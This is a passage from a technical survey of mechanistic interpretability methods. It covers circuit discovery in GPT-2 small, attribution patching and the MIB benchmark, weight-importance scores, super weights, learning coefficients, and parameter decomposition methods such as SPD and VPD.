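The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary". With their queries as the receiver, path patching picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8. These attend to the second "John", and patching them makes the name movers attend more to the first "John". Path patching into the values and keys of these four heads then led to still earlier ones, which detect the repetition. The final circuit has 26 heads:

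| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass on the repetition and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
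| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Unexpectedly, the induction heads here pass the position of the first "John" to later heads instead of predicting the next word as they did for "Vera Holt".

Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads write by replacing their outputs with ones from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99 when the new outputs indicated the wrong position but the right name, and only to 1.77 when they indicated the right position but the wrong name. With both wrong it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The heads therefore seem to pass on both the position and the name, and the position matters more.

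When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean, the circuit retained 87% of the original logit difference. Each head in the circuit also made a difference of at least 1% in some setting. The circuit did worse on completeness, which requires it and the full model to respond similarly when the same heads are removed from both. They did respond similarly when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst combination to remove found one that left the two 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the full model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

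The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by finding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" repeated Mary's name before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

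### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers unexpectedly, when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had started to supply "Mary", and that one of the negative name movers had switched from suppressing the name to promoting it. They suspected that dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, caused this backup behaviour, but they didn't test the idea.

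When part of a model is ablated, other parts can compensate, which is called self-repair. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which ablating an entire layer led later layers to compensate. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Self-repair can reverse the apparent importance of components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of noising on the IOI task, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. The name movers contribute more to the task, but noising them activates the backups, which compensate for the damage. The researchers then repeated the measurement while holding various later components at their normal values, so that those components couldn't compensate. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold,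 the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Path patching avoids much of this problem because it freezes the other heads, and so Wang and colleagues found the name movers before they knew about the backups. But freezing every later component would measure only the direct effect. And when Vaidyanathan and colleagues built freezing into a method for finding circuits, freezing all the eligible later heads made the circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama.

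### Automated search

Working back from the output by hand is slow. Conmy and colleagues automated much of it with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components:

1. Start with the full graph $G$ and visit the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from the other prompt. Call the current graph $H$ and the graph without this edge $H_{\text{new}}$.
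3. Delete the edge permanently if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried this on sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did less well in other settings, and the results depended heavily on the choice of second prompt. In one case they also depended on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. Order can matter because, if either of two heads can supply the answer, ACDC may delete whichever it tests first and then have to keep the other.

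ACDC also has to run the model for every edge it tests, and it has to do so in sequence because each decision depends on the earlier ones.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces these runs with one gradient calculation. It estimates the effect of patching a component as

$$\big(c(x) - c(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial c}\bigg|_{x}$$

The first factor is the change that patching would make to the component's output, and the second is how strongly the score responds to small changes in that output. Running the model on each prompt gives the first factor for every component, and one backward pass gives the second.

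Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections in the same way. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes what $v$ reads from the stream by the change in $u$'s output, so the score is

$$\big(c_u(x) - c_u(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\bigg|_{x}$$

where $\text{in}_v$ is the input to $v$. The same three passes are enough to score all 32,000 edges.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate throughout the change, which is often false. In the two-number example, the head adds 2 to the second coordinate, which also turns on the neuron. The gradient with respect to the head's output is 4, with 1 from the direct effect and 3 from the neuron. With zero as the replacement value, attribution patching gives the head $4 \times 2 = 8$, but the head's true total effect is 5. EAP shows where the error comes from. It correctly assigns 2 to the edge from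 the head to the score, but it assigns $3 \times 2 = 6$ to the edge from the head to the neuron. Cutting that edge lowers the score by only 3 because the neuron switches off halfway through the change, which the gradient doesn't account for.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over $Z$ steps between the two values:

$$\big(c(x) - c(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial S}{\partial c}\bigg|_{\text{step } k}$$

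As the head's output rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 4 for the second. The average is 2.5, so the exact total effect is $2.5 \times 2 = 5$. Averaging over a few steps only approximates this. With five steps, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 2.8 and the estimate is 5.6.

There are two versions for edges. EAP-IG-inputs blends the embeddings of the two prompts and runs the whole model on each blend. Every component then changes at once, so the result isn't an exact effect of any single component, even with many steps. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model one layer at a time, which takes longer. For one pair of prompts, the costs are roughly:

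| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of $n$ components or edges | $n + 2$ | 0 |
| ACDC with $n$ edges | up to $n + 2$, in sequence | 0 |
| Attribution patching or EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG-inputs with $Z$ steps | $Z + 2$ | $Z$ |
| EAP-IG-activations with $L$ layers | $ZL + 2$ | $ZL$ |

With five steps on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG-inputs needs about a dozen passes and EAP-IG-activations needs about 120, while exact edge patching needs tens of thousands. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a common compromise is to rank edges by gradients and then test the top ones with real interventions.

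### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on the same tasks. It uses four models with up to 8 billion parameters, and covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method ranks the parts of a model, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, patching the rest with values from a second prompt. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$, scaled so that 0 means no better than patching everything and 1 means the same logit difference as the full model. The benchmark then computes

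$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits for a large logit difference, even one larger than the full model's. CMD (circuit-model distance) penalises any departure from the full model, so lower is better. These are CMD scores, with averages calculated from the published results for 11 combinations of model and task:

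| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run on all |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run on all |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
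| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method overall, counting both measures. On CMD alone, its average lead over plain EAP is small, and plain EAP does better on the hardest questions. Whole components score badly partly because keeping one counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.

The poor result for exact patching on Qwen-2.5 is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked its edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81 and exact patching only 0.28. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is so slow, which may explain some of its low score. But exact patching also tests edges separately, while the benchmark removes many at once, so it doesn't measure what happens when an edge and its backups are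 removed together.

Later methods train on many removals at once. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for each component by gradient descent. At each step, the method picks a random circuit size, mostly keeps the highest-scoring components, blends the others towards their values on the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the answer. It ranked first on the MIB leaderboard with an average of 5.6; the runner-up averaged 1.95.

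That lead is less impressive than it looks, because a circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 requires circuits that far overshoot the model they are supposed to explain. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated the released circuits by CMD on 12 combinations of model and task. They summed 1 − CMD across the combinations, so a perfect total would be 12. The released circuits scored 1.0, and those found by their own method, JuntaLearner, scored 9.1.

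JuntaLearner patches whole sets of components and learns which sets do the most damage. On attention heads in three models, it performed about as well as exact patching of single heads. On a scale where 1 is best, its average necessity score was 0.65, compared with 0.64 for exact patching, and both scored 0.59 for faithfulness. Its main advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the slowest task took about 15 minutes instead of 97. In the same comparison, plain EAP beat its integrated-gradients version on both measures when the methods ranked heads by signed scores. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the units and the measure, so the MIB ranking doesn't hold in general.

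### From components to weights

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1% of the model, but they are counting combinations of a head and a token position. Using a head at even one position requires all of its weights, so the circuit's 26 heads, out of 144, account for 18% of the attention weights. The researchers also left every MLP intact in all the scored tests. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of those together destroyed the behaviour. The 26 heads hold about 5 million weights and the MLPs about 57 million, so the circuit as tested uses nearly three-quarters of the 85 million weights in the model's layers.

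The interventions also treat each head as a unit. GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights per head, and patching a head's output can't show which of them the task depends on. Path patching into a head's queries, keys or values narrows this down to a matrix, but not to particular entries. And as with "Nobel Peace", a head's output may be partly due to the weights of earlier heads.

Checking what the weights do takes a separate test. Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a name mover's $W_{OV}$ and the unembedding matrix, and looked at the five highest logits. The original name was among them more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is evidence that the name movers' weights copy names in general. They skipped the corresponding checks for the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, so the evidence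 for those heads comes mostly from attention patterns and patching.

Larger models may not have such a short list of heads to check. Gao and Gao found that about 90 heads in a 4-billion-parameter model helped retrieve the right label, and none contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. Removing six of the heads that prepare this information had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers.

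Since the weights are the same on both prompts, Arora and colleagues patch them between two versions of a model instead, such as one before and one after further training. If $\theta_b$ and $\theta_s$ are the two sets of weights, they run the model with

$$\theta = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b)$$

where $\alpha$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each group of weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. By learning which groups to switch, they can find the changes in weights responsible for a change in behaviour. But a weight with the same value in both versions gets no credit, however much the behaviour depends on it.

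## How are individual weights scored?

Researchers score a weight within a single model by how much the model's loss would rise if they set that weight to zero. Testing all 28 million weights in the layers of the 67-million-parameter model would mean running it over the same texts 28 million times, so most scoring methods estimate the rise from derivatives.

### Scores from one expansion

Let $L$ be the average loss over some texts, and let $g$ and $h$ be its first and second derivatives with respect to one weight $w$. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so a Taylor expansion gives

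$$\Delta L = -g w + \tfrac{1}{2} h w^2 + \cdots$$

The weight's magnitude, $\lvert w \rvert$, is the score that takes the least compute, because it requires no runs of the model. It ranks weights in the same order as the second term would if $h$ were equal for all of them, but $h$ varies widely. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), removing the smallest weights damaged language models more than pruning with either of two methods that use more information. One of these, Wanda, multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input.

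Gradient times weight keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion of the loss. One forward and one backward pass over the texts give this score for every weight. However, training pushes the gradient of the average loss towards zero, even for weights that matter. Suppose the loss is $(w-2)^2$ and training has reached $w = 2$. The gradient is 0, so the first-order score is 0. The second derivative is 2, so the second term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$. This matches the true increase in loss from removing the weight, $(0-2)^2 - 0 = 4$. If training had stopped at $w = 1$, the two terms would be 2 and 1, and the true increase would be 3. Two terms give the exact answer here only because the loss is quadratic.

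Training doesn't push the gradient of a particular logit difference to zero, so the first-order score is more useful for a specific behaviour than for the average loss.

LeCun and colleagues introduced the second-order score $\tfrac{1}{2} h w^2$ in 1989, under the name Optimal Brain Damage. They assumed that the network was at a minimum, so that they could drop the first term. Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1993, also lets all the other weights adjust to make up for the missing one. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights, the cost after the best adjustment is

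$$\frac{w^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ww}}$$

This score is good for compressing a network but doubtful for attribution, because a weight scores low if other weights could compensate for its removal, even if the model relies on it now. The Hessian for 28 million weights would have nearly 800 trillion entries, so practical versions treat small parts of the network separately.

The Fisher information is a more convenient second derivative. To estimate it for one weight $w$, we sample a token $y$ from the model's predicted probabilities and square the gradient of $\log p(y)$ with respect to $w$. Averaging over many samples gives $F$, and $\tfrac{1}{2} F w^2$ approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. The effectiveness of virtual weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* is a score of this kind.

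The Fisher score is only a local estimate of the KL divergence caused by removing a weight. Suppose a model chooses between "her" and "his" and its logit difference is a single weight, $w = 2$. It gives "her" a probability of 0.88, so $F = 0.88 \times 0.12 \approx 0.105$ and the score is 0.21 nats. Removing the weight makes the two words equally likely, and the true KL divergence is 0.33 nats. The estimate is too low because the curvature increases as the model becomes less certain.

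| Score | Formula | Work needed for $n$ weights |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w \rvert$ | None |
| Gradient times weight | $-gw$ | One forward and one backward pass over the texts |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac{1}{2} h w^2$ | A further backward pass for second derivatives |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w^2 / 2[H^{-1}]_{ww}$ | Inverting an $n \times n$ matrix |
| Fisher | $\tfrac{1}{2} F w^2$ | Forward and backward passes, squaring the gradient for each sampled token |
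| Actual removal | $L(0) - L(w)$ | $n + 1$ forward passes over the texts |

Actually removing weights is feasible for a sample of weights in a small model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights from four models. Some removals changed the loss by more than 0.001, and others by less than a millionth, which is too small to measure reliably. They then had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%.

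In two models trained to have mostly zero weights, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. So in ordinary models, even an exact score seldom leads to a short description of what a weight does.

### Why the scores don't add up

If we remove two weights together, the second-order estimate has an additional term, $h_{12} w_1 w_2$, where $h_{12}$ is the mixed second derivative. Scores for single weights leave this out. Four small examples show how much can go wrong:

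| Relation | Loss | Weights | Cost of removing each | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| Cancellation | $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ | 3, −3 | 9, 9 | 0 |
| Chain | $(w_1 w_2 - 6)^2$ | 2, 3 | 36, 36 | 36 |
| Backup | $(\min(1, w_1 + w_2) - 1)^2$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

In the first two cases, the interaction term corrects the total. It adds 2 when the weights each supply part of the output and subtracts 18 when they cancel each other out. For the chain, it makes the estimate worse, predicting 144 instead of 36, because the loss is no longer quadratic when both weights change. For the backup, every derivative is zero, so no expansion around the current weights can show that the model needs at least one of the two. Even where interaction terms would help, computing all of them would be difficult because 28 million weights form about 390 trillion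 pairs.

### Learned masks

Another approach is to search for a whole set of weights that is sufficient for a task. Trying every set is impossible, and *Effective Neural Network $L_0$ Regularization With BinMask* (2023) notes that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used gradient descent instead. They froze the weights $w$ of BERT, an early transformer that analyses text, and multiplied each one by a mask value $z_i$ between 0 and 1. Their method, subnetwork probing, learns a number $\theta_i$ for each mask value by minimising

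$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(z \odot w)\big] + \lambda\, \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} P(z_i \neq 0)$$

where $d$ is the number of mask values. The first term is the loss on the task, and the second is the expected proportion of weights that remain. This is an $L_0$ penalty, meaning that it counts nonzero values regardless of their size. Simply shrinking a mask value from 1 to 0.5 therefore earns nothing.

Gradient descent can't adjust a plain on-off switch, so Cao and colleagues used the hard concrete distribution from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (2017). It draws a random number between 0 and 1, with $\theta_i$ determining how likely high values are, stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and moves anything outside 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. The mask is therefore often exactly 0 or 1, but its probabilities change smoothly with $\theta_i$:

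$$P(z_i \neq 0) = \sigma\Big(\theta_i - \beta \log \frac{0.1}{1.1}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how sharply the values concentrate near 0 and 1. With $\theta_i = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the mask is 0 about 23% of the time, 1 about 23% of the time, and in between the rest of the time. Cao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it fixed.

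They mostly masked whole neurons, though the method also works on single weights. With a small trained classifier on top, the masked model labelled parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy. When they randomized the weights in BERT's layers, kept only the word embeddings, and searched for a mask again, accuracy was still 87.5%. For grammatical parsing, the gap was much larger, with 86.9% for the trained weights and 54.3% for the random ones. Part of speech depends largely on the word itself, so the embeddings and the classifier explain some of the accuracy with random weights. Still, the result shows that masking can make a model perform a task using weights that never learned it.

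A successful mask is evidence that the weights it keeps can do the task, but weaker evidence that the full model uses them for it. Masks can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. *Break It Down* (2023) adds a useful check by removing the subnetwork the search found and testing what the rest of the model can still do. Subnetwork probing remains in use, for instance in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

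### Super weights

A few individual weights have a very large effect on a model's performance. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. (Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Removing 7,000 of the other largest weights, including some larger ones, reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point.

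The super weight is in the second matrix of an early MLP. It multiplies a neuron activation that is already large and writes a huge value to one coordinate of the residual stream, which stays there through all the later layers. Setting the weight to zero makes the model assign far more probability to words like "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9%. When Yu and colleagues restored the huge value but left the weight at zero, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

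A super weight can be found by running one prompt and looking for an MLP whose input and output both contain an extreme value. The super weight connects those two values. Most of the models examined had no more than three. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar result for whole MLPs. In models that send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts, a handful of the experts are crucial.

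Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, and it ruined their predictions every time. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by magnitude and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but their results don't establish this, because choosing by magnitude could have missed the super weights in those models. Their work also suggests that important weights aren't necessarily good ones to change. In one model, training only the largest weights reduced accuracy to chance, while training the same number of random weights improved it.

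A single weight can matter this much partly because of the model's coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would not change the neuron's importance, but it would spread the super weight over the neuron's whole output row, so no single entry would matter as much.

### Importance and responsibility

A super weight would rank near the top for choosing between "her" and "his", and just as high for French spelling or computer code. It is necessary for the choice of pronoun but doesn't explain that choice. To find weights that are specifically responsible for one behaviour, we can subtract each weight's score on a control dataset from its score on the behaviour. Suppose removing a super weight raises the loss by 5 nats on both pronoun prompts and other text, while removing another weight raises it by 0.5 nats on pronoun prompts and 0.01 nats on other text. The super weight has the higher score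 on pronoun prompts, but after the subtraction it scores 0 and the other weight scores 0.49.

The contrast is designed to remove weights that the behaviour shares with everything else, so the remaining weights usually can't produce the behaviour by themselves. The result also depends on the data used for the contrast. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested BalancedSubnet, which learns a weight mask that raises the loss on memorised passages but keeps it low on other text. In a 7-billion-parameter model, exact recitation of passages from the training data fell from 99.9% to 6%, but recitation of memorised historical quotations, a different kind of text, fell only to 60%. The mask mostly covered weights specific to the kind of passage it was trained on.

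### Curvature and memorisation

Merullo and colleagues developed an alternative that scores directions in a weight matrix instead of single entries. At each position, a weight's gradient is an entry of the input $x$ times an entry of the backward signal $\delta$. If the two vary independently, the Fisher information of the whole matrix is approximately

$$F_W \approx \mathbb{E}[x^\top x] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta^\top \delta]$$

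where $\otimes$ forms every product of an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second. This approximation, K-FAC, makes it possible to find directions of high and low curvature without building the full Hessian. Each direction pairs an eigenvector of the first matrix with one of the second, and its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues, $\mu_i \lambda_j$. If the weight matrix contains an amount $c$ of this direction, removing it costs about $\tfrac{1}{2} \mu_i \lambda_j c^2$. This is the second-order score again, but for a pattern across the entire matrix.

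Directions used for memorised passages tend to have low curvature when it is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a single text in 10,000 and zero on the others, while another has a curvature of 1 on every text. Their averages are 0.01 and 1, so the first direction looks unimportant overall even though it is vital for one passage.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the highest-curvature directions that made up 60% of the total curvature. Exact recitation fell to 3.4% on the training passages and 16% on the quotations, while perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

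| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Low curvature therefore seems to indicate narrow use, of which memorisation is just one example. The method also finds what many memorised passages have in common, not the weights behind any particular passage. Removing the matrix's smallest singular directions is simpler and needs no data. It left 3.0% and 17.5% recitation in this model, where K-FAC's advantage over it was small. The advantage was larger in a 1-billion-parameter model. Local loss landscape decomposition also looks for directions in parameter space, but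 across a whole network.

### The local learning coefficient

Second derivatives can miss structure even when we calculate them perfectly. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ has a Hessian of zero at its minimum $(0, 0)$, yet changing both weights does raise it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the shape of such a minimum by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume usually follows

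$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is roughly the number of additional bits we need to specify the weights when we halve the permitted error. For an ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda = d/2$. It is lower when the weights can change together in many ways without affecting the loss.

In the chain example, $\lambda$ reveals a redundancy that single-weight scores miss. When the loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 6)^2$, removing either weight raises the loss to 36, so both look essential. But any pair whose product is 6 works equally well, so together the two weights specify only one number. The settings within the permitted error form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which gives $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ instead of the 1 we would expect for two weights.

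For a real network, Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by adding noise to the weights, letting gradient descent pull them back, and recording how much the loss rises on average. An extra force keeps the weights near their starting point. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises this force as ad hoc and the sampling as slow.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to parts of a model. They changed the weights of one attention head at a time, measured the loss on one kind of data, or did both. In two-layer models without MLPs, induction heads had lower coefficients than heads that memorise many short phrases, which makes sense because induction is a simple rule. Two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general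 text but different ones on computer code. Ablation confirmed that the head with the higher coefficient on code was more involved in repeating patterns with punctuation and special characters. The true coefficients for these models are unknown, and the researchers trust the order of their estimates more than the exact values.

### Susceptibilities

A learning coefficient has no sign, so it can't show whether a head supports a prediction or opposes it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, address this by calculating how a component would respond if a certain continuation became slightly more common in the data. For component $C$ and token $y$ after context $x$, the susceptibility is

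$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss from changing only the weights of $C$, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and the covariance is over small random changes to the weights. Baker and colleagues compare each value with the component's average. If changes to a head that worsen the model overall also tend to worsen its prediction of "her", the value is negative and the head supports "her". If they tend to improve that prediction, the value is positive and the head suppresses it.

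Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of a 3-million-parameter model on many tokens and looked for the main patterns of variation. The strongest pattern distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends. The second separated the heads of the known induction circuit from all the others in each of four training runs, although it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the effects of ablating the heads. The researchers take this to mean that susceptibilities provide new information, and the recovery of the induction circuit supports that interpretation. Small changes also keep the model closer to its normal state than removing a whole head does.

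*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens in a 14-million-parameter model and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as exponents in formulas and words that begin sentences. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because the paper calculated one value per attention head, the clusters show which tokens draw on similar combinations of heads, but not which weights inside those heads are responsible.

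## Can the parameters be split into separate mechanisms?

Scores for single weights depend on arbitrary coordinates, and susceptibilities treat a whole attention head as one unit. Parameter decomposition learns its own units instead. If $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights in a model, the aim is to write it as a sum

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \cdots + \theta_C$$

in which every part is simple and the model needs only a few of the parts on any one input. Removing the others should leave the output on that input unchanged. Parts like these would be good candidates for the model's separate mechanisms, such as the one that stores a particular fact.

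The pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, shows how parameters could be split into separate mechanisms. Its weight matrix has one row per feature. When only one feature is active, the network needs only that feature's row, so the natural decomposition is five matrices that each contain one row and zeros elsewhere. Standard factorisations can't find this decomposition. For example, singular value decomposition would split the matrix into only two parts, because it has rank 2.

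### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, published in January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It trains a set of parts $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each as large as the model's whole parameter vector, using three losses:

- The first is the mean squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$, so that the parts add up to the model's weights.
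- For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output on an input $x$. It adds up the $k$ parts with the highest estimates to get a new parameter vector $\kappa(x)$, and runs the model with that. The loss is the difference $D\big(f(x;\theta),\, f(x;\kappa(x))\big)$ between the two outputs.
- The third is $\sum \lvert\lambda\rvert^p$, where $\lambda$ runs over the singular values of every matrix in the chosen parts and $p$ is below 1. This favours parts that have low rank and occupy few layers.

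On a network with five features in two dimensions, APD found one part for each feature. The parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short.

APD was also impractical for real models. Each part is as large as the model, so splitting the layers of the 67-million-parameter model into a thousand parts would take 28 billion numbers. Researchers also have to choose $k$ in advance, although they wouldn't normally know how many mechanisms an input uses. Finally, APD relies on gradients, which can give wrong estimates of the effect of removing something, as we saw with ReLUs.

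*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take far less memory. Small trained networks estimate which pieces matter on each input, so nobody has to choose $k$. SPD shrinks the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output, instead of relying on gradients to estimate importance. On the same kind of network, the lengths of the pieces were correct to within 1%.

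Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a 2×2 identity matrix into the middle of the network. Every input passes through this matrix, so it should count as a single mechanism made of two rank-one pieces. SPD found these two pieces and the five for the features, whereas APD failed on this network.

SPD's results also cast doubt on one of APD's apparent successes. Braun and colleagues had trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and APD split both of its MLP matrices into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD split the first matrix the same way, but it treated the second as one large mechanism that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a poor choice of $k$. They had been unsure which result to expect, so even in a toy network the correct decomposition was partly a matter of judgement.

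Two faults in SPD became clear on language models. First, shrinking pieces by random amounts seldom finds the most damaging combination to remove. When researchers trained a decomposition with only random shrinking and then searched for damaging combinations, they found some that made the output worse than random. Second, some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs. adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds a loss for each fault.

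### How VPD works

VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called parameter subcomponents, and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c} v_c^\top u_c + \Delta$$

A subcomponent reads its input $x$ along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$, so it adds $(x \cdot v_c)\,u_c$ to the matrix's output. Specifying a subcomponent of a 768×768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, compared with about 590,000 for the whole matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

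A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, assigns each one a causal importance $g_c$ at every position in the text. An importance of 0 means we should be able to remove the subcomponent at that position, fully or partly, without affecting the output. An importance of 1 means it has to stay. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

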